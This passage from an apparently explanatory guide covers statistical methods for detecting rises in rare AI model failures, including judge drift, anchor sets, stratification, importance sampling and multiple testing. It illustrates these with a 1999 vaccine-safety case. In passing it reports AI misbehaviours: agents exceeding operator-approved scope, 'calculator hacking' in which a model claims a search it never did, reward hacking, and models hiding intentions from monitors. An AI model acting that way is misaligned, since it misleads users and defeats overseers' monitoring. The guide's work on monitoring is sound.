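A baseline of 1 in 100,000 is too low to establish with thirty examples or to monitor for changes with a few hundred prompts. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the expected detection time as roughly ln(1/α) divided by the information per observation. That information is the average daily gain of the CUSUM score, calculated per response instead of per day. If a model's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, each response carries 0.044 units of information, and with α at 5%, detection takes about 70 responses. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, each response carries 0.0000039 units, and detection takes about 775,000 responses.

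### The rotavirus vaccine of 1999

U.S. health officials detected a rare harm from a vaccine, and acted on it, long before they could say how common it was. On August 31, 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control groups. If the vaccine made no difference, there would be a 39% chance of at least 5 of the 6 cases falling in the vaccinated group, by the conditional test for two counts. The label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and officials asked doctors to report cases.

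Between December 1998 and early June 1999, the national reporting system received 10 reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. In the previous eight years, it had received four involving other vaccines. By July 7 the rotavirus vaccine total had reached 15, and on July 16 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended postponing use of the vaccine.

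The 15 reports did not, on their face, show an excess. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the notice that announced the decision, gives the normal rate as 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so 14 to 16 cases should have occurred by chance in the week after a dose, and 12 of the reported cases occurred in that week. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and nobody knew what share, so the true number could have been much higher.

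The timing of the cases was more revealing. Twelve infants fell ill within a week of a dose and only one in the second week. If the vaccine had no effect and doctors reported cases from both weeks equally often, the chance of such an uneven split would be about 1 in 600. The unknown reporting share only partly cancels in this comparison, because a doctor is more likely to suspect a vaccine, and report the case, when the illness follows within days.

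Two early studies suggested that the risk was higher after vaccination. At a health provider in northern California, the risk in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the normal one, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, the rate in that week was similar to California's. CDC wrote that neither the studies nor the reports were conclusive, but that their consistency raised "strong concerns". Postponing vaccination would also do little harm, since the next rotavirus season was four to six months away and more data would arrive before then. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* records that the agency's advisory committee withdrew the recommendation on October 22. By the end of the year, the system held 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August.

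Estimating the risk took much longer. CDC first estimated one extra case for every 2,500 to 5,000 infants vaccinated, according to Peter and Myers (2002) in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, a summary of a September 2001 workshop. A 19-state study, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, then estimated one in 4,670 to 9,474, and a study of ten health care organizations estimated one in 11,073. Hospital records suggested an even smaller effect. In ten states, infant admissions for intussusception rose by only about 1% while the vaccine was in use, or 4% after allowing for an earlier decline. The US health research agency AHRQ notes that CDC's relative risks had implied a rise of 23% to 100%.

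More than two years after the suspension, the workshop settled on an estimate of about one in 10,000, with a range from one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. By then nobody seriously doubted that the risk rose after a first dose. In the two large studies, the risk three to seven days afterward was 37 and 30 times normal, though even those ratios had intervals spanning roughly a factor of ten.

The case also shows why it eventually matters to estimate how common the harm is. Suspending the vaccine was sensible in the United States, where the virus killed 20 to 40 children a year, but could be wrong in countries where it killed far more. Health ministries there needed the estimate to compare the vaccine's harm with its benefit.

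### What outsiders can learn from published rates

An outsider can run any of these tests on a developer's figures if the developer publishes, for each period, the number of flags, the number of responses checked, and enough about the judge to show that it stayed the same. A rate alone is not enough. OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with real use, for example, gives a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 responses for one misbehavior of GPT-5.4. At that rate, a fixed test with about 57,000 responses from each of two periods would detect a doubling 80% of the time. But a single rate for one model gives no trend, and a second rate without the number of responses checked would give a ratio of unknown precision.

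The 8,600 coding transcripts in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* are a better starting point, because the number of transcripts is known and judges labeled the failures. A second sample of the same size, labeled by the same judges, could reveal a tripling of any failure that occurs at least once in about 1,200 transcripts. Detecting rarer failures or smaller rises would require larger samples. OpenAI's report of a 175% rise in the word "goblin" uses the most reliable detection method, since a program can search for a word, but calculating the chance error in that percentage also requires the underlying counts.

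Incident reports are harder to use. Between May and September 2026, leading developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents went beyond what operators had approved. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues that the published totals can't be put on a common scale with benchmark results. It proposes recording whether each attempt ends in approved completion, a safe stop or an escape from the permitted scope, and using the number of permitted retries as the exposure. Without a measure of exposure, a rise from five incidents in one quarter to ten in the next could mean that agents had become twice as dangerous or that people had used them twice as much.

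## Checking whether a trend comes from the failures or from the measurement

Heavier use can look like a rise in failures, but a measured rate can also climb because the judge has become stricter or because the sampling method has begun to find failures it used to miss. Collecting more data only makes such a false trend look more certain. The developer has to test the measurement itself, which usually takes much less work than the original measurement.

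### When the judge changes

Many developers use another company's model as the judge, and that company can update it without notice. If the new version is stricter, every failure rate it measures will appear to rise. Typically, the measured rates of several unrelated failure types jump on the same day, with no change to the monitored model.

Li detects such changes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already labeled. After every five new answers from the monitored product, the judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor, and an e-process tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones has changed. Because the anchors stay the same, a shift in the gap has to come from the judge. Other e-processes test whether the quality of the product's answers is falling. If the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm, or within a set number of answers after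 it, the monitor attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the product.

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers or summaries, with 200 anchors and any change starting at answer 300. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the anchors, Li detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after 500 to 550 answers. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored after every 20 answers, Li detected the switch in 7% of runs.

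A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores, which could set off the quality alarm. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of those runs, the product had also become worse. The monitor is designed to report only the judge in such cases, so a developer who fixes the judge still has to check the product again.

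On unchanged streams, the e-process raised a false alarm 3% of the time, while the repeated 5% test from the previous section raised one 75% of the time for chatbot answers and 67% of the time for summaries.

Li's judges give every answer a quality score, so a shift in the average becomes visible within a few hundred answers. A judge of rare failures needs different anchors, because 200 random rollouts would probably contain no failures. Suppose the anchor set contains 200 known failures, and the judge catches 180 of them (90%) in March but only 140 (70%) in June. If the number of real failures it flags outside that set stayed the same, failures must have become about 29% more common.

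Anchors are much less useful for detecting changes in false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 1 good rollout in 1,000 would flag 0.2 on average in a set of 200, so even a doubling of its false alarm rate would go unnoticed. A better check is to run the new judge on all the saved rollouts from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the old judge flagged 40 of them and the new one flags 70. If the new judge then flags 105 rollouts in an equal batch from the latest checkpoint, the flag rate has risen 1.5 times. Comparing 105 with the original 40 would wrongly give 2.6 times. Williams and colleagues recomputed GPT-5's results on an older test because the graders had changed.

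An unchanged judge can also become less sensitive as the models it evaluates change. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The judge would then miss more deception, even though its scores on the old anchors stayed the same. Adding newly discovered failures to the anchor set reduces this problem. Li also recommends relabeling the anchors from time to time, in case the standard for a good answer has changed.

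### When false alarms hide a rise

As an earlier example showed, false alarms do not cancel in a ratio. When failures are rare, most of the rollouts flagged by even a fairly accurate judge are false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 good rollout in 1,000, while the true failure rate rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

| In a million rollouts | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
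|---|---|---|
| True failures | 10 | 100 |
| Failures flagged | 9 | 90 |
| Good rollouts flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,009 | 1,090 |
| Real failures among 300 flags chosen at random | about 3 | about 25 |

The total number of flags rises by only 8%. Even with a million rollouts of each checkpoint, a test on those totals would detect the tenfold rise in failures 55% of the time. Flags would also rise by 8% if the failure rate stayed constant and the judge's false alarm rate went from 1 to 1.08 in 1,000.

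Reading the flagged rollouts solves most of this problem. The developer takes a random sample of the flags from each checkpoint, has people decide which are real failures, and calculates

confirmed rate = flag rate × share of the sampled flags that are real

The confirmed rate excludes false alarms, so its expected value is the true rate multiplied by the share of failures that the judge catches. If that share stays constant, it cancels in the ratio between the two checkpoints' rates. If the developer read 300 flagged transcripts from each checkpoint and found 3 real failures at the earlier one and 25 at the later one, the confirmed rates would be about 10 and 91 per million, a ninefold rise. This would require reading 600 transcripts instead of two million. If real failures made up the same share of the flags at both checkpoints, the chance of finding at least 25 of the 28 in the later sample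 would be about 1 in 73,000.

The readers shouldn't know which checkpoint a transcript comes from, since someone who expects a rise may judge the later ones more harshly. An audit of flags can't find the failures that the judge missed. At the later checkpoint, the judge misses 10 failures per million rollouts, so finding one would take reading about 100,000 unflagged transcripts. The known failures in an anchor set are a better way to measure how many the judge misses.

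Another remedy is to subtract the initial flag rate, as Lyu and colleagues in effect do by requiring a rise of five percentage points in two successive evaluations. This works well for large rises, but in the example above it would leave a difference of 81 between two counts of about 1,000, and chance alone produces differences of around 46.

Audits also have to continue, because false alarms may become more common as a model or search program adapts to the judge. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find prompts that make open models behave strangely or harmfully. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and they report that such searches often exploit gaps like this in a judge. They had people label the transcripts the search found, then revised the judge's instructions until its labels matched the human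 ones.

### When users or tasks change

A model's overall failure rate is an average over everything people do with it. If a risky use becomes more popular, the average rises even if the model is no more likely to fail at any particular task.

| | Rollouts in May | Failures | Rollouts in June | Failures | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 900,000 | 9 | 700,000 | 7 | 1 in both months |
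| Long coding tasks | 100,000 | 20 | 300,000 | 60 | 20 in both months |
| All | 1,000,000 | 29 | 1,000,000 | 67 | 2.9, then 6.7 |

The overall rate has more than doubled, and chance would produce such a difference less than once in 10,000 times. Users do encounter more failures, which matters for planning. But a developer who returned to an earlier version of the model in response would gain nothing.

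A stratified comparison checks for this by comparing each group only with itself. When the groups have few failures, the developer can combine them into a single ratio, known as the Mantel–Haenszel ratio. For each group, let n₁ and n₂ be the earlier and later numbers of rollouts, and k₁ and k₂ the numbers of failures:

R = Σ [k₂n₁/(n₁ + n₂)] / Σ [k₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)]

Short chats contribute 3.9 to both sums and long coding tasks contribute 15, so the ratio is exactly 1.

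A change in use can also hide a rise. Suppose both groups' rates doubled in June, to 2 and 40 per 100,000, but long coding tasks fell to 2% of use. The overall rate would be 2.8 per 100,000, slightly lower than in May.

Stratifying works only for differences the developer has recorded. If coding tasks became longer in June, the failure rate for that group would rise without any change in the model. Running both models on the same prompts avoids the problem. Williams and colleagues did this with the openings of real conversations. They also gave one model openings from two periods to test the effect of the conversations themselves. Switching from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's changed the new model's failure rates by at most a factor of about 2.5.

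They also found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Some of that variation came from changes to the instructions OpenAI gives the model, so users don't account for all of it. It is still a good reason not to judge a new model by comparing its first week with its predecessor's last.

Both rates in a comparison have to come from the same setup. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. Their replayed conversations gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, well below GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0. Comparing those two figures would have suggested a large drop, but the real rate tripled. Comparing two replays can cancel some of the error. For hateful content, the replayed rate rose from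 14.3 to 25.1 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

Replaying agents' work is harder, because the model's actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses from those files and services. When the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, and records of past responses, a model asked to identify the real run was right only about half the time. When the simulator lacked that access, the model was right 88% of the time. A developer who improves such a simulation between two checkpoints also has to repeat the earlier measurement with the new version, because the new simulation could itself change the measured failure rate.

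### When an estimate covers later failures better

Importance sampling can create false trends of its own because, in practice, it measures only the failures that the proposal produces reasonably often. If these make up 1% of all failures at an early checkpoint and 50% at a later one, a true tenfold rise looks like a 500-fold rise. A similar distortion occurred on a far larger scale in EleutherAI's experiment. A slope much steeper than any the developer has seen in failures common enough to count directly is a reason for suspicion.

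The effective sample size shows how evenly an estimate depends on the sampled failures. If their weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

(Σw)² / Σw²

Fifty failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50. If one weight is as large as all the others combined, the effective sample size is 3.9, and the estimate is about as reliable as one from four equally weighted failures. Yang and colleagues monitor the effective sample size while they train a proposal and use it to adjust how far the proposal may move from the original model. If it is low at any checkpoint, the slope is unreliable.

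A high effective sample size is not evidence of good coverage. The 300 equally weighted test deletions in the earlier example had an effective sample size of 300, the highest possible, but the estimate was ten times too low. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, tested a sampler that reproduced one of eight clusters in a distribution and ignored the other seven. Its effective sample size was about 99% of the maximum, although it missed 87% of the distribution. When a sampler reproduces one part of a distribution perfectly and none of the rest, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size can reach its maximum even when coverage is very poor.

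Detecting the missing failures requires information from outside the proposal. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) compares samples with a separate reference set, which reveals a gap only if the set includes examples from it. A developer could use the real failures from direct counts and user reports as the reference set. The developer can then calculate each failure's probability under the model and under the proposal. The proposal covers a failure poorly if it is less likely than the model to produce it.

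The developer can also build a second proposal differently. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) discusses the same blind spot in statistical approximations, and notes that starting from several widely scattered points can reveal clusters that a single attempt misses. If two proposals give very different slopes, at least one slope is wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if the proposals would miss different failures. EleutherAI compared reasoning from three sources, but all three described how to cheat, so they would all have missed the accidental cheats. A developer with two proposals can also draw half the rollouts from each and weight every failure by p/(½q₁ + ½q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are its probabilities under the two proposals. A failure that at least one proposal produces often then won't get an extreme weight.

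A control model is one the developer doesn't expect to change in the relevant way, such as a copy trained for the same number of steps on harmless data. EleutherAI used two controls, and neither cheated in more than 10% of attempts. If a control's estimates rise as steeply as the main model's, the method is producing at least part of the trend. If they stay flat, that is weaker evidence that the trend is real, because coverage may improve only once a model begins to cheat deliberately, which the control never does. Rerunning an old checkpoint is a good test for changes in the judge or the sampling software, but it doesn't test coverage either, because the checkpoint's failures stay the same.

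Counting failures directly at one later checkpoint gives a lower limit on the rise that doesn't depend on any importance-sampling proposal. Suppose 50,000 rollouts of an early checkpoint contain no failures and 50,000 of a later one contain 50. By the rule of three, the early rate was below 6 in 100,000, and the later rate is about 100 in 100,000, so the true rise was at least about 17-fold. The later count can also be used to measure the error in the importance-sampling estimate at that checkpoint, but not at earlier ones.

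### When a developer watches many failure types

A developer who tests 100 failure types for a rise at the 5% level should expect five false alarms if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 types, so the expected number at the same level would be one.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each type then has to reach 0.05/100, or 1 in 2,000, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. This makes the tests much less sensitive. With equal batches, a type with no earlier failures needs 11 later ones to be flagged, instead of 5. The sample-size formula for two counts gives about 53 expected failures before and 107 after to detect a doubling 80% of the time, instead of 19 and 39, so the developer needs 2.8 times as many rollouts.

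Li applies the same correction to e-processes. Tracking five measures of quality in each of six topics means running 30 e-processes at once. At a permitted false alarm rate of 10%, a bettor's fortune then has to reach $300, instead of $10, before the monitor raises an alarm.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The developer sorts the 100 probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/100, where k is its position in the list. Every type up to that position counts as a rise. If the four smallest probabilities are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0030, and the rest are far larger, the first three types count as rises, because the third probability is below its threshold of 0.0015 but the fourth is above its threshold of 0.0020. Only two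 would count under Bonferroni's threshold.

When rollouts are easy to produce, a developer can instead test all 100 types at the 5% level, then use fresh rollouts to retest only the types that raised an alarm. Of the five expected false alarms, an average of 0.25 would survive the retest. The fresh data also give a less biased estimate of each rise, because the largest rises in the first test are partly due to chance.

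### When nobody monitors the failure that is rising

A developer who monitors 100 types of failure can still miss another type. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) applies its title to failures during which every available measurement looks normal. In one case it cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive checks while the diversity of its outputs fell 6.5-fold.

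Some traffic may also go unmonitored. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, business accounts and use through OpenAI's programming interface, among others. A failure that occurs mainly with attached files could become ten times more common without affecting any of their rates.

A developer can check how well its monitoring catches known kinds of failure by planting transcripts that contain them among the ordinary ones and counting how many produce a report. If 45 of 50 planted cases produce a report one month and only 30 of 50 the next, something in the process has become worse. Planted cases test the filters and sampling steps as well as the judge, while an anchor set tests only the judge. They could therefore reveal, for example, that a filter discards every conversation with an attachment. They can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant, and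 they will make monitoring look too good if they are more obvious than real failures.

Open-ended searches look for problems without a predefined list. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, it wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows of a user's data, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained. But a search that starts from unhappy users tends to miss failures that please users, such as convincing false answers.

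Williams and colleagues calculated how rare a new type of failure could be before their search would miss it. They assumed that the search would find any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses, and that there were at most ten new types. On those assumptions, it had a 95% chance of finding every type more common than about 1 in 35,000. A failure at 1 in 100,000 would appear about 7 times on average, and ten or more times only 17% of the time. They have little evidence for the first assumption beyond one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, which the search found in retrospect. Planting ten copies of each of several invented failures would test it more directly.

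Searches are poor at measuring trends. Sheahan found that newer judges detected more of the real problems, so a search may find more problems only because its judge has improved. Chowdhury and colleagues found more than 1,300 patterns of behavior in six models. Some patterns appeared in 1% of responses to a prompt and others almost every time. The search selected those prompts, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users would see the behavior.

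Xu's check compares how many clusters, or kinds of failure, a search finds with its full effort and with a quarter of it. If the full search finds more, there are probably others it has missed. In one test, however, the search found the same four of eight clusters both times, so the check gave no sign of the other four. Xu also proves that no finite number of queries can rule out an unseen cluster.

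When a search finds a new type of failure, the developer should write a judge for it and run the judge on saved rollouts from before the discovery. Otherwise the record will show no cases from before someone first looked, and the failure will seem to have appeared suddenly.

### A checklist for a reported trend

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, lists what a sound report of reward hacking should state. It includes the unit that the report counts, whether the model could inspect the tests, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what is an exploit, and whether the behavior persists after the developer closes the loophole. Someone judging a trend should also ask these questions:

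1. How many failures and how many trials are behind each point, and could one faulty task or one user have caused most of the failures?
2. Did the same judge label every point, and has anyone checked it on fixed examples or rescored the old rollouts?
3. Has anyone read a random sample of the flagged rollouts from each period, without knowing which period they came from?
4. Does the trend remain when each group of users or tasks is compared only with itself, or when both models answer the same prompts?
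5. If the rates are estimates and not counts, do a second proposal and a control model support the trend, and is there a direct count for at least one point?
6. How many failure types did the developer test, how often, and did the rise appear again in fresh data?
7. Which kinds of failure and which parts of the traffic did the monitoring leave out?
8. How large would an error have to be to explain the whole trend? One benchmark in the survey gives exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning. A small change in a judge could explain a rise of 20%, but it would take a very large one to explain a 23-fold difference.
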